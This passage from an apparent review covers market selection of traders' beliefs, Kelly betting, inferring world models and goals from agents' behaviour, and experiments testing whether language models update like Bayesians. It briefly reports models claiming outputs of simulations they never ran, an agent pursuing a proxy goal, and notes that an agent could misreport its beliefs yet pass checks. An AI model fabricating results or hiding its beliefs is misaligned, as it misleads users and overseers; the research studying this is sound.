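None of these bettors is best in both environments. The Bayesian with the wide prior has a guarantee for any sequence of outcomes, but only relative to the best fixed stakes. After a reversal, the best fixed stakes are 50–50, which earn nothing.

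The second hybrid is for a trader whose list of hypotheses may omit the truth. She bets as a Bayesian while tracking how a no-regret algorithm would have done. If the Bayesian strategy falls far enough behind, she switches to the algorithm permanently. The threshold for switching rises roughly in proportion to the square root of time, because a Bayesian with the truth on her list can also fall behind for a while through bad luck.

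Easley and colleagues prove that if one of the hypotheses is true, the chance of switching by mistake within T rounds is at most 1/T, and the expected regret stays bounded. If none is true, regret grows no faster than about √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

The second guarantee offers little protection in practice. The simulated Bayesian who considered 80%, 90% and 30% when the truth was 70% loses about 0.028 nats a round relative to a bettor who knows the truth. If she plans for a million rounds and never stakes less than 10% on either state, under the threshold formula she waits about 560,000 rounds before switching. By then she is about 15,800 nats behind, so the no-regret algorithm would have left her with about e¹⁵⁸⁰⁰ times as much money. A tighter threshold would help but would also cause more false alarms. Easley and colleagues did not simulate either hybrid, so their case for both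 is theoretical.

Easley and colleagues note that when payoffs add up instead of multiplying, a slow learner can keep earning in every round without being driven out.

### Reading a model from a changing record

Richens and colleagues' method for extracting a world model assumes that the environment's probabilities never change. Suppose their robot's door opens on 70% of pushes for one month and 30% for the next, and that the robot adapts immediately. With ten pushes, the robot switches from turning right to turning left at k = 7 in the first month and at k = 3 in the second. An observer who pools the two months finds that for every k from 3 to 6, the robot turned right in one month and left in the other. Averaging the two switching points gives a 50% chance that the door opens, which was wrong in both months.

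Keeping the periods separate solves this problem only if the agent adapts quickly. For most of the 100 weeks after the reversal, the ordinary Bayesian stakes about 70% on rain, so a model extracted from her bets in that period describes the weather before the reversal. For the shopkeeper whose beliefs keep cycling, the extracted model would depend on when the observer looked.

If the changes follow a fixed rule, such as a 1% chance of reversal each week, the observer can treat the current regime as a hidden part of the environment's state. The enlarged environment is then stationary, and Nayebi's result about memory implies that a competent agent must keep track of the regime, provided its goals require different bets in different regimes. If the changes follow no fixed rule, the observer can't model the environment this way.

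Even a long record of an agent's behaviour in a stable environment may reveal little about how it will respond to change, just as the medical AI's record with familiar patients did not show what it would choose for new ones. After many weeks with a 70% chance of rain, the ordinary Bayesian stakes 70% on rain, and a bettor with the same hypotheses and a 1% mutation rule stakes at most 69.6%. Five dry weeks in a row would make the difference clear, because the second bettor's stake could fall from 69.6% to 48% while the first bettor's stayed at 70%. But while the chance of rain remains 70%, an observer would have to wait almost 600 weeks on average for such a run.

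## What happens when objectives differ or change

The bettors in the changing-weather example all reinvested everything they had. Real traders spend part of their wealth, and how much they spend depends on what they want. When agents have different aims, the wealth of one with false beliefs can grow faster than that of one with true beliefs. An observer who is wrong about an agent's aims can also misread its beliefs.

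### Patience against accuracy

Economists measure a trader's patience by a *discount factor* β, the value she puts on satisfaction next period relative to the same satisfaction now. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, work through a market much like the betting pool. Each period, a trader spends a fraction 1 − β of her wealth and divides the rest among the possible outcomes in proportion to her probabilities. Everyone faces the same prices, so long-run growth rates differ only in the *survival index*

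ln β − D(p‖q),

which adds a term for patience to the growth law. The table compares three traders when the true chance of rain is 70%.

| β | Belief in rain | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 70% | 0 | −0.051 |
| 0.98 | 60.4% | 0.020 | −0.040 |
| 0.98 | 50% | 0.082 | −0.102 |

The second trader's wealth grows faster than the accurate trader's. Her false belief reduces her log wealth growth by 0.020 a period, but the accurate trader's falls by 0.031 because she spends 5% of her wealth each period instead of 2%. If the two start with equal wealth, the second typically has three times as much after 100 periods and about 65,000 times as much after 1,000. The market price of a bet on rain settles at 60.4%, the probability the second trader assigns to rain. With β = 0.98, she would still have beaten the accurate trader with any belief between about 58% and 80%.

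Some objectives eventually ruin an agent whatever it believes. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes Dutta and Radner's study of firms that maximise the expected value of the dividends they pay their owners. Such a firm pays out everything above a certain level of reserves, and a run of losses eventually exhausts the rest. After a long time, nearly all surviving firms may be ones that did not maximise expected dividends.

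### Why attitudes to risk can drop out

In 1992 Blume and Easley showed that among traders who all save the same fraction of their wealth, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth (Kelly bettors) end up with all of it. But Sandroni (2000) points out in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* that if nobody does this, the richest traders need not be the best predictors. Suppose a trader correctly believes that rain is 70% likely but is twice as averse to risk as a Kelly bettor. At even money she stakes only 60.4% of her wealth on rain and the rest against it. A Kelly bettor who wrongly believes that rain is 65% likely stakes 65% on rain. That is closer to the true probability, so the Kelly bettor's wealth grows faster than hers.

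In the later models, traders choose how much to save. Sandroni showed that if traders are equally patient and some have correct expectations, only the ones with correct expectations survive. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended this result to any economy where total resources stay between fixed limits and markets are *complete*, meaning people can trade a separate claim on every possible event. In such an economy, survival depends only on traders' patience and beliefs.

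The proof starts from the fact that trade in complete markets leaves no exchange that would benefit both sides. At that point, for every possible history of events up to time t, the quantity

λ βᵗ × (the trader's probability for that history) × (her marginal utility)

is the same for every trader. Here λ is a fixed weight for each trader, and marginal utility is the satisfaction she would get from a little more consumption. If one trader has a lower survival index than another, her marginal utility grows without limit relative to the other's. The other trader can't consume more than the whole economy produces, so her marginal utility can't fall to zero. The first trader's must therefore go to infinity, which means her consumption goes to zero. The shape of her utility function affects how fast this happens but not whether it happens.

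This result holds for any fixed number of overconfident traders, even though they can earn higher average returns. Suppose each trader bets at even money on a separate coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Staking 70% of wealth on heads and the rest on tails earns an average of 16% a round. Staking 90% on heads earns an average of 32%, but a typical trader who does this loses money. DeLong and colleagues argued that a few lucky members could keep a large overconfident group growing. Blume and Easley reply that this works only if the number of traders goes to infinity before time does. With a fixed number, even the lucky members eventually lose, and the group's share of wealth falls to zero.

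DeLong and colleagues' argument would be much stronger if the traders pooled their winnings and divided them equally after every round, because their independent risks would then largely cancel. A large population of organisms facing separate risks is in roughly this position, and there selection does favour a higher average number of offspring.

Several traders can also tie for the highest index. If the chance of rain is 50% and two equally patient traders put it at 40% and 60%, neither has a long-run advantage. The logarithm of their wealth ratio follows a random walk, so each at times holds almost all the wealth, and the price never settles. When traders also differ in patience, an accurate trader can tie for the highest index and still vanish if there are at least four possible outcomes and her beliefs lie in the middle of the survivors' beliefs.

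### Markets in which the index fails

Complete markets matter because they let accurate traders bet against inaccurate ones. Blume and Easley give an example with only one asset, which always returns 2 for every 1 invested. One trader knows this, and another thinks it returns 3. Both have preferences that make them save a larger share of their wealth when they expect a higher return, so the first saves 25% and the second 37.5%. Since both earn the same return, the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the accurate trader's grows by a factor of 1.5 each period. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate trader has 1.7% of their combined wealth after ten periods.

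The example depends on how saving responds to expected returns. With logarithmic utility, the two traders would save the same fraction and neither would gain. If they were more averse to uneven consumption, the optimist would save less and a pessimist could win. According to Blume and Easley, Sandroni found that markets favour accurate traders with logarithmic utility even when markets are incomplete. But other preferences are common in economic models. *Belief heterogeneity and survival in incomplete markets* (Coury and Sciubba, 2006) shows that incomplete markets select for a range of beliefs whatever the traders' discount factors.

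Growth changes the index even when markets are complete. Suppose total resources grow at a rate g, and γ measures how strongly a trader dislikes uneven consumption (γ = 1 is logarithmic utility). Her index becomes

ln β − D(p‖q) − γg,

apart from a term that is the same for everyone. If the economy grows by 2% a period, an accurate trader with γ = 3 loses 0.06 from the last term. An equally patient trader with γ = 1 and a relative entropy of 0.02 loses only 0.04 in total, so she wins. At growth rates below 1% the accurate trader would win. Economists usually call γ risk aversion, but Blume and Easley note that the same thing would happen with no risk at all. Someone who wants steady consumption spends more now in expectation of a richer future.

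In these models, a single number sets both how cautious an agent is about risk and how willing it is to shift consumption over time. *Recursive preferences* let these vary separately. Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, found that with such preferences the less accurate of two agents can take over, or both can coexist, over a broad range of plausible parameter values.

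The formulas in QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* can be applied to two investors who each have a risk aversion of 5 and whose saving does not depend on the returns they expect. The economy's growth varies by about 2% a year. One investor knows the average growth rate and the other overestimates it.

| Overestimate of annual growth | Long-run result |
|---|---|
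| Less than about 0.18 percentage points | The optimist takes over |
| 0.18 to 1.6 points | Both survive |
| More than 1.6 points | The accurate investor takes over |

The accurate investor is so cautious that she holds far less of the risky asset than Kelly's rule recommends. The other investor is also cautious, but a little optimism brings her holdings closer to the rule. Too much optimism makes her wealth so volatile that she loses more from the volatility than she gains from the higher average return.

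Dindo (2019), in *Survival in speculative markets*, analyses traders' survival through their "effective beliefs", which describe how they spread their consumption across possible outcomes. Effective beliefs are closely related to implicit beliefs. Selection can act on them directly, but a trader's actual opinion affects them only in combination with her preferences.

### When rivals respond to an error

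In the markets above, nobody tries to influence anyone else. In a game, a false belief can benefit the player who holds it because of how other players respond to it. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability*, by Kevin He and Jonathan Libgober, gives an example with pairs of firms that choose how much to produce. Suppose each unit's price exceeds its cost by 12 minus the two firms' total output. If both firms know this, each produces 4 units and earns 16.

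Now a few firms enter that believe an extra unit of output lowers the price by only half as much as it does. They learn the general level of demand from the prices they see. Against an accurate rival, a mistaken firm produces 6. The rival's best reply is to cut its output to 3, which leaves a margin of 3 on each unit, so the mistaken firm earns 18. Because the entrants are rare, accurate firms mostly face each other and earn 16, so the false belief spreads.

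The entrants' model fits their data perfectly, so its relative entropy from the truth is zero on everything they observe. But it is wrong about how prices respond to output. The entrants see a margin of 3 at a total output of 9 and conclude that the margin would be 7.5 if nobody produced anything. It would actually be 12, but they never observe zero output.

The error is less profitable when every firm makes it. In the same example, if all firms were mistaken, each would produce 4.8 and earn 11.52. A lone accurate firm among them would earn only 10.24, because its mistaken rivals would produce more than it did. Selection can therefore spread and maintain a false belief that leaves every firm poorer.

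The model assumes that firms can recognise which type of rival they face, and that beliefs settle much faster than the types' shares of the population change. The result depends on recognition. If firms couldn't tell the types apart, they would all face the same mix of rivals, and accurate firms would make the best reply to it, so no firm with a false model could earn more. The result is therefore more plausible for rivals who meet often or have a reputation than for anonymous competitors.

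Which error helps a firm also depends on which firms it competes with. In *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (He and Libgober, 2020), firms receive private signals about demand and may misjudge how closely a rival's signal matches their own. Firms that slightly overestimate this similarity can displace accurate firms when rivals meet at random, but underestimating it is an advantage when each type meets only its own kind. Both errors help only if firms have to learn how output affects prices, and would be a disadvantage if firms knew this from the start.

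*Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2020) shows how an error can last even without rivals. In its model, each generation learns from the previous generation's data, and models spread when they lead to actions with higher payoffs. A few people may then adopt a broader model that includes the old one and fits the data better.

In one example, people choose an effort level of 3, 4 or 5, and their income equals their effort plus or minus some luck. They pay a sixth of their income in tax up to about 5.3, and eleven-twelfths of anything above that. The best choice is 4. People who think the tax rate is the same at all incomes choose 5, because they mistake the average rate for the rate on extra income.

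Someone whose model allows that the rate might rise with income will fit the data better. But all the data come from people near the point where the rate jumps, so this person concludes that it rises steeply everywhere and chooses 3. They do worse than people with the cruder model, and the better-fitting model dies out. Adding the exact truth to the model would have led to the right choice, but here the model improves in steps, and one of those steps is harmful.

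Fudenberg and Lanzani also describe how a losing model can help others. If its followers try an action that others would have considered equally good, their results may show everyone else that the action is better. The others then keep their old model but change their behaviour. A false belief that concerns only actions nobody takes can persist, because no data contradict it.

### An observer who has the goal wrong

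Richens and colleagues' procedure for extracting a world model requires the observer to know what the agent is trying to achieve, and it can go wrong if the observer is mistaken. Suppose the door in their robot example opens on 70% of pushes. The value the robot places on completing a goal is multiplied by 1.5 for each time the door opens along the way, but the observer believes that the robot cares only about completing the goal it was given.

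When the robot compares the two branches of a goal, it weighs each opening by 0.7 × 1.5, or 1.05, and each failure by 0.3. It therefore chooses exactly as if the odds of opening were 3.5 to 1 instead of 7 to 3, which corresponds to a probability of about 78% instead of 70%. The observer's estimate is 0.8 with ten pushes, 0.78 with 100 and 0.778 with 1,000. Longer goals make the estimate more precise, but it approaches about 0.778 rather than 0.70.

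This is consistent with the theorem, because the robot is not competent at the goals the observer set. Suppose the robot succeeds if it turns left and the door opens at most 77 times in 100, or if it turns right and the door opens more than 77 times. Turning left would succeed about 95% of the time and turning right about 5%, yet the robot turns right. As goals get longer, the robot comes closer to always failing in its worst cases, and the theorem then guarantees nothing about the estimate.

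An observer who recorded the robot's successes would notice the problem but might misdiagnose it, because a robot that wanted only to complete its goals, and wrongly believed that the door opened on 78% of pushes, would make all the same choices. This is the same problem of state-dependent utility as before, except that the state is the door opening rather than a wet Saturday.

Engineers can build a second door that opens on exactly half of all pushes and let both robots become familiar with it, an option that observers of the weather don't have. The procedure will return 50% for the robot with the false belief about the first door and 60% for the one that values openings. Dividing that robot's estimated odds by 1.5 corrects the estimates for both doors. But this assumes that the robot values openings of the two doors equally, which the observer can't check from these choices alone.

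Many hidden aims distort the observer's estimate less. If the robot also valued each opening for its own sake, its choices would not change, because it pushes the door equally often whichever way it turns. If turning left were worth 40% as much as success, the observer's estimate would be 0.6 with ten pushes, 0.68 with 100 and about 0.69 with 1,000. This preference changes the robot's choice only when the two branches have fairly similar chances of success, which happens over a narrower range of frequencies as goals get longer. A hidden aim causes a lasting error when its influence grows with the length of the goal.

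### Objectives that change

Developers often change a network's objective during training. When a language model is trained first to predict text and then to earn reward, an observer who doesn't know about the change may mistake its later probabilities for forecasts. Such an observer of the model that Barzdukas and colleagues trained would conclude that almost all the transcripts had been Alice's.

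A policy can also keep following an old objective. Suppose an agent starts out indifferent between two actions and trains for 500 units of time while the first action returns one unit more than the second. The developers then swap the two returns and train it for another 100 units of time. Under the ordinary policy gradient described earlier, the extra training undoes only the last 100 units of the original training, so the agent still chooses the first action about 99.9% of the time. Under the replicator equation, its preference is even stronger. An observer who knows only the current objective will conclude that the agent thinks the first action returns more.

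A bonus for randomness reduces this problem by limiting how strongly the agent can come to prefer one action, so the agent has less to unlearn when the objective changes. Mutation helps a population in much the same way after the weather changes.

Even when the objective stays constant, a network may learn to pursue something else that usually earns reward. The cheese-seeking agent trained by Elliott and colleagues went through a stage when it reliably headed for the top-left corner, wherever the cheese was. The simpler explanation is that it was seeking the corner, but an observer who assumed it was competently seeking cheese would infer that it expected to find the cheese there. Both explanations fit the agent's behaviour when the cheese is in the corner. Showing it cheese elsewhere would help to distinguish them, as long as the observer knew that the agent could see the cheese.

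If an agent's aims change after deployment, a correct table of transition probabilities remains correct, because the door opens just as often whatever the robot wants. But an estimate that depended on the old aims changes. If the robot stopped valuing openings, the observer's estimate would fall from 78% to 70%, as though the robot had learned something about the door. Comparing several doors can help to distinguish a change in aims from new information. A change in how much the robot values openings in general multiplies the estimated odds for every door by the same factor, whereas new information about one door should change only the estimates for that door and any others the robot considers similar.

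## What experiments on trained networks show

According to the theory of meta-training, a network that learns many tasks by log loss should predict like a Bayesian if training brings it close enough to the lowest possible loss. But *Learning Source Structure* points out that a good average loss does not show that a network is Bayesian. In the earlier example of two equally common coins with an 80% and a 40% chance of heads, the ideal forecast for the second toss is 67% after heads and 50% after tails, which gives an average log loss of 0.659 nats. A network that ignores the first toss and always predicts 60% scores 0.673, only 2% worse. Experimenters therefore have to compare a network's forecasts with the Bayesian ones case by case, or look inside the network.

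### Small networks with known answers

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained networks with memory on 14 kinds of task whose ideal behaviour can be calculated. In ten, the network predicted a series of random observations, such as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. In the other four, it chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts, so it had to balance trying both against using the better one. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and the hidden bias or payouts changed between episodes. The prediction networks learned by minimising log loss, and the slot-machine networks by a policy-gradient method.

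They trained ten networks on each task. The forecasts were almost identical to a Bayesian's, and the slot-machine networks earned almost the same reward as an ideal player. Training runs differed at first but all converged on Bayesian behaviour. The match in forecasts is direct evidence of updating, because the weights stay fixed during an episode and only the contents of the memory can change the forecasts. But the tasks were simple. For example, a Bayesian predicting coin flips needs to remember only the numbers of heads and tails.

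In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) studied harder inference problems. They trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to sample from the whole posterior distribution for several common statistical models. On real datasets, the samples were similar in quality to those from the best standard methods. The networks were trained only for inference, so the result shows what training can achieve, not how a general-purpose language model behaves.

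The training objective also affects how agents behave. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) changed the meta-training objective and produced agents that were sensitive to risk and behaved differently when they lacked knowledge about a situation. An observer who assumed that such an agent maximised its average reward could mistake its caution for pessimistic beliefs.

### More tasks than a network can memorise

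Whether a network counts as Bayesian also depends on the prior that researchers compare it with. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), transformers had to infer a hidden linear rule from example inputs and outputs. The researchers varied how many different rules appeared in training but kept the total number of training sequences fixed. A Bayesian learner whose prior matches the training mixture considers only the rules in it, so it can't learn a new one.

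With up to about 64 rules, the network's errors closely followed this Bayesian's. The network did as well as possible on familiar rules but could not solve new ones. With far more rules, its errors no longer matched the Bayesian's, and it began to solve new rules. Above roughly 2,900 rules, small networks learned much as they would have from an unlimited supply.

The title calls this behaviour non-Bayesian, but that is true only if the prior is limited to the rules used in training. A Bayesian who thought any rule possible could also learn new ones. The network is slightly less accurate on familiar rules, but it can learn rules that were not in training. The same trade-off applies to the bettor with a wide prior, who falls behind a bettor whose short list of hypotheses includes the truth but overtakes one whose list omits it.

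### Letting a language model imagine the data

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests language models for the *martingale property*. The test doesn't require knowing the mixture of tasks in a model's training text, which nobody can write down for a general-purpose model. A Bayesian's forecasts have this property because imagined data contain no new information, so imagining data leaves her forecast unchanged on average. Suppose she has no initial opinion about a coin and sees seven heads in ten tosses. Her forecast for the next toss is 8/12, or 66.7% heads. If she imagines that toss before forecasting the one after it, she imagines heads two-thirds of the time, which raises her forecast to 9/13, and tails the rest of the time, which lowers it to 8/13. Her average forecast is still 66.7%.

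Falck and colleagues ran three synthetic experiments on models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the models generated only a short continuation of the data, their forecasts stayed steady on average, but over longer continuations the forecasts drifted. The models' uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data as a Bayesian's would. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian. They warn that a drug company using such a model to fill in the missing patients in a half-finished trial could get different predictions depending on the order in which it filled them in.

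The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because a Bayesian's forecasts have this property only if she thinks the order of the observations doesn't matter. The bettor who expects the weather's odds to reverse about once in 100 weeks follows Bayes' rule perfectly and still fails the check. When she puts the chance of rain next week at 69.6%, she puts it at 69.2% for the week after, and her forecasts for later weeks drift towards 50%. A language model might fail for the same reason, since many sequences in ordinary text change as they go on. It could then be updating correctly from a wrong assumption about coins. Passing the check doesn't prove much either, because a forecaster who moves a tenth of the way towards each outcome passes even though she gives recent tosses more weight than old ones.

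*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) refines the method by using the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer instead of estimating them from samples, so that sampling noise isn't mistaken for a change in belief. Agents that act are harder to check, because many output only actions and don't predict what they would observe next. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) addresses this by building two versions of such an agent that also predict their future observations.

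### What reasoning changes

Newer language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) measured how much this helps them update their probabilities. In the ProteinWorld task, a model chooses among six experiments to identify which of eight fictional classes a protein belongs to. The prompt gives the prior and all the probabilities needed to interpret the results, so there is a correct posterior at every step. They also had models play Twenty Questions with animals, and compared each model's probabilities with those Bayes' rule gives from the model's own judgements of how likely each answer is for each animal. This comparison tests only whether the model is consistent with itself.

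Without reasoning, all five models strayed far from Bayes' rule after a few experiments. The probability they gave the right answer ended up, on average, at least 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian who chose its own experiments. The three models that supported reasoning came close to the exact posterior in the simple version of ProteinWorld when they used it. The best of them, Gemma 4 31B, identified proteins as well as the ideal Bayesian did, and in Twenty Questions it stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

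In a harder version of ProteinWorld, no formula gives the probabilities of the results, so a model has to estimate them by simulation. Models identified the need for simulation without any hint, but when they had no way to run code, they sometimes reported the output of simulations they had never run. With access to Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal Bayesian.

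These results show that models can calculate a posterior when they are given the prior and the likelihoods and asked for it. They are weaker evidence about what models do when a task only implicitly calls for updating. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) proposes a measure that can help here, the correlation between changes in a model's log odds and the changes its own likelihoods imply.

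*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied this measure to repeated games. In an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, early updates were about the right size, but later ones were too small. The correlation alone could miss this kind of error, since a model that always moved its log odds half as far as it should would still have a perfect correlation. The paper found the error by also measuring the slope of the relationship.

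### Looking for beliefs inside

An agent's forecasts can match a Bayesian's even if it computes them differently. Mikulik and colleagues therefore also examined their networks' memories. They trained a second network to translate a memory state into the state, such as a count of heads and tails, that a Bayesian would have after the same observations. For both kinds of task, the Bayesian's outputs from the translated states closely matched the original network's.

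Translating the Bayesian's states into the network's worked less well. A Bayesian is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but the network's memory may differ between the two, so the counts of heads and tails don't determine it. The network stores more information than the task requires, and its training doesn't reward discarding the excess. This fits Nayebi's result that a competent agent must draw certain distinctions, which doesn't rule out its drawing others.

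Successful translation is not strong evidence by itself. In the slot-machine tasks, the memories of *untrained* networks often translated about as well as those of trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network's memory ends up in a different state after each history, so a flexible translator can compute the counts from it.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) applied a stricter standard by allowing only a linear translation, which can't do much computing of its own. Its transformer was trained to predict symbols from a source that moves between three hidden states. A point in a triangle can represent a Bayesian's belief about the current state, with each corner standing for certainty about one state. Each new symbol moves the point, and the points the Bayesian can reach form a fractal.

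The transformer learned only to predict the next symbol, but the researchers found that a flat projection of its *residual stream*, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, closely resembled the fractal. Closer matches went with lower loss. This is much stronger evidence of an internal Bayesian mechanism than accurate forecasts are, because the network contains the intermediate results of the Bayesian calculation in an easily readable form.

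Finding a representation inside a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. To establish that, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the output changes accordingly. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes a dispute of this kind over transformers trained on the board game Othello. One group argued that a linear representation of the board has a causal role in the network's output, while another found that the network's world model was fragmented. Even an intact representation of the board would be a world model only in the weaker sense of a record of the present state.

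### Forecasts that guarantee someone else a profit

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested whether language models' forecasts are coherent. They gave 15 models the recent returns of a stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. In one case, a model gave 40.00% to a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations and 38.33% to one between 0 and 1. These add up to 78.33%, but the model gave 81.67% to a return between −1 and 1. Someone betting at these probabilities could make money whatever the stock did by buying bets on the two narrow ranges and selling a bet on the wide one.

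Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence by the largest profit that such a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. When each question was asked in a fresh session, the average ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with *Brier scores* (the average squared error of the models' probabilities) all between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, but the size of the gap in coherence between models was a poor guide to the size of the gap in accuracy. Next-day stock returns are very hard to predict, which leaves little room for a good forecaster to do better than the rest.

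Coherence depended heavily on the prompt. Telling GPT-OSS-120B how often past returns had fallen in each range made its forecasts more coherent, but giving it a procedure for making the forecast made them much less coherent. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could increase the guaranteed profit tenfold.

Seeing its earlier answers can also make a model's probabilities more coherent. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for related forecasts about politics, technology and other current events, in 30 scenarios. When each question came in a separate conversation, the answers usually broke a rule of probability more than half the time. Within a single conversation, this happened in three of the 30 scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one for Gemma 4 31B. These models can apply the rules, but they don't use one coherent set of probabilities across separate conversations.

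Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offer a partial explanation. They had two models reason about the same case five times, and after each round of reasoning they asked for a probability several times. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the rounds. A model's belief about a case therefore depends partly on the conversation, and an observer who combines answers from many conversations may be combining different beliefs.

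### Do choices match stated probabilities?

A model's actions might have nothing to do with its forecasts, even if those forecasts are perfectly coherent. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts and actions on four medical diagnosis tasks, using GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In separate conversations, each model gave the probability that a patient had a condition and chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

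Their two tests can be run without knowing how bad a model considers each kind of mistake. The first checks whether the model's choices contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease and diagnoses half of them. If 40% of those it diagnosed turn out to have the disease and only 20% of the others do, its choices distinguished patients whom its stated probabilities did not. The second checks whether the model is more likely to diagnose the disease when its stated probability is higher. Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent's behaviour passes both tests exactly when some roughly rational agent who held the stated probabilities could have behaved the same way.

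All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test for extra information, though the failures were small for the stronger models. Adding the choice to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting a patient's condition by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and 15% for Llama. In nine combinations, choices clearly moved in the right direction as stated probabilities rose. Only one combination clearly broke this rule.

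Extra information in the choices isn't necessarily a sign of concealment, because a model that merely rounded the probabilities it reported to the nearest 10% would also fail the test. Yamin and colleagues accept that a sophisticated agent could misreport its beliefs and still pass, so passing doesn't prove honesty.

Smolin and Wilder tried to recover a model's belief from its behaviour. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked three questions about probability and 13 that called for decisions, including bets. If one belief explains all 16 answers, an observer should be able to infer that belief from some of the answers and predict the rest.

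This worked well for the most capable models. The inferred belief ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the best models, a single stated probability contained more than 90% of the predictive information in all the other answers combined. Weaker models were much less predictable.

Smolin and Wilder also described the same decision in three ways. They told a model to act if the probability was above 20%, that missing a real case was four times as bad as a false alarm, or that acting was a bet that would win four points or lose one. An agent that maximises its expected payoff would act above 20% under all three descriptions. The strongest of three models they compared in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra, came close to doing so. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the decision was described as a bet, perhaps because they were averse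 to risk or failed to follow the instructions.

Interpretationists look for this kind of evidence, but it doesn't solve the old problem of separating beliefs from values. Smolin and Wilder set the scale of the inferred belief by assuming that the probabilities a model states match, on average, the ones it holds. A model that understated every probability and lowered its thresholds for action to match would look the same as one that stated the probabilities it held. The experiment is good evidence that a single quantity underlies many answers, but the value assigned to it depends on that assumption.

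Models can also be poor at predicting their own choices. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) used a language model in place of consumers. The model's stated probabilities of buying implied a markedly different demand curve from its actual choices.

In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), three models predicted whether six others would answer maths and logic questions correctly. When the models bet a fictional currency on their predictions, the size of the bets gave a signal of confidence that yes-or-no answers did not. This fits the earlier point that a divisible stake reveals more than a choice between two options.

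### Models with money to lose

In *KellyBench*, agents bet on football matches throughout the 2023–24 English Premier League season. After each day of matches, an agent's reward is the change in the logarithm of its money, the same quantity as in the growth law. Agents get historical data and a computer for building forecasting models. The table gives averages over five runs for each language model.

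| Model | Return over the season | Number of bets | Log loss above the market's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | 115 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | 202 | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | 221 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | 360 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | 178 | 0.080 |

All of them forecast less accurately than the market, and the least accurate lost the most, as the growth law would suggest. But the law assumes that everyone bets all their money, divided among the outcomes in proportion to the probabilities they assign. At odds with no bookmaker's cut, a bettor who did this with GPT-5.4's log loss would have lost about 84% of its money over 115 bets. GPT-5.4 lost far less because it staked little. In one run, it concluded that it had no advantage over the market and cut its bets to pennies. Kelly's rule recommends betting nothing in that case, but *KellyBench* requires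 at least one bet on each day of matches, so penny bets are close to what the rule recommends.

Many agents discussed Kelly's rule and then didn't follow it. In 7 of the 25 runs, the agent wrote code for Kelly staking but never used it when betting. One run of Kimi K2.5 ended with an accidental bet of 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton. An observer who took this for a Kelly bet would infer that the agent was at least 98% sure of the result.

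The season also tested how agents cope with change. Runs in which the agent kept retraining its forecasting model lost 11% on average, while runs in which it never adapted lost 70%. The stronger language models were the ones that adapted, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adapting. The language models date from early 2026, and their losses don't show how newer ones would do.

Stakes differ between agents for reasons other than belief. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) had four agents bet on the tournament's 104 matches. Grok's stakes rose with its confidence in the result (a correlation of 0.85), but had a correlation of only 0.13 with the difference between its probability and the market's. The paper calls the link with confidence Kelly-like, but for a single bet, Kelly's rule is to stake a fraction (p − q)/(1 − q) of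 one's money, where p is one's own probability and q is the market's. Someone who is 80% sure should stake nothing if the market's probability is also 80%, while someone who is 50% sure should stake a sixth of their money if the market's is 40%.

Claude bet slightly more when it was less confident (a correlation of −0.20), because it bet heavily on unlikely results that it thought the market had undervalued. Kelly's rule can recommend such bets, but only if the bettor's probabilities are better than the market's. Claude's bets of this kind tended to lose, and it was the only agent to lose money overall. An observer who inferred each agent's confidence from its stakes would be fairly accurate for Grok, but would often mistake Claude's less confident bets for its more confident ones.

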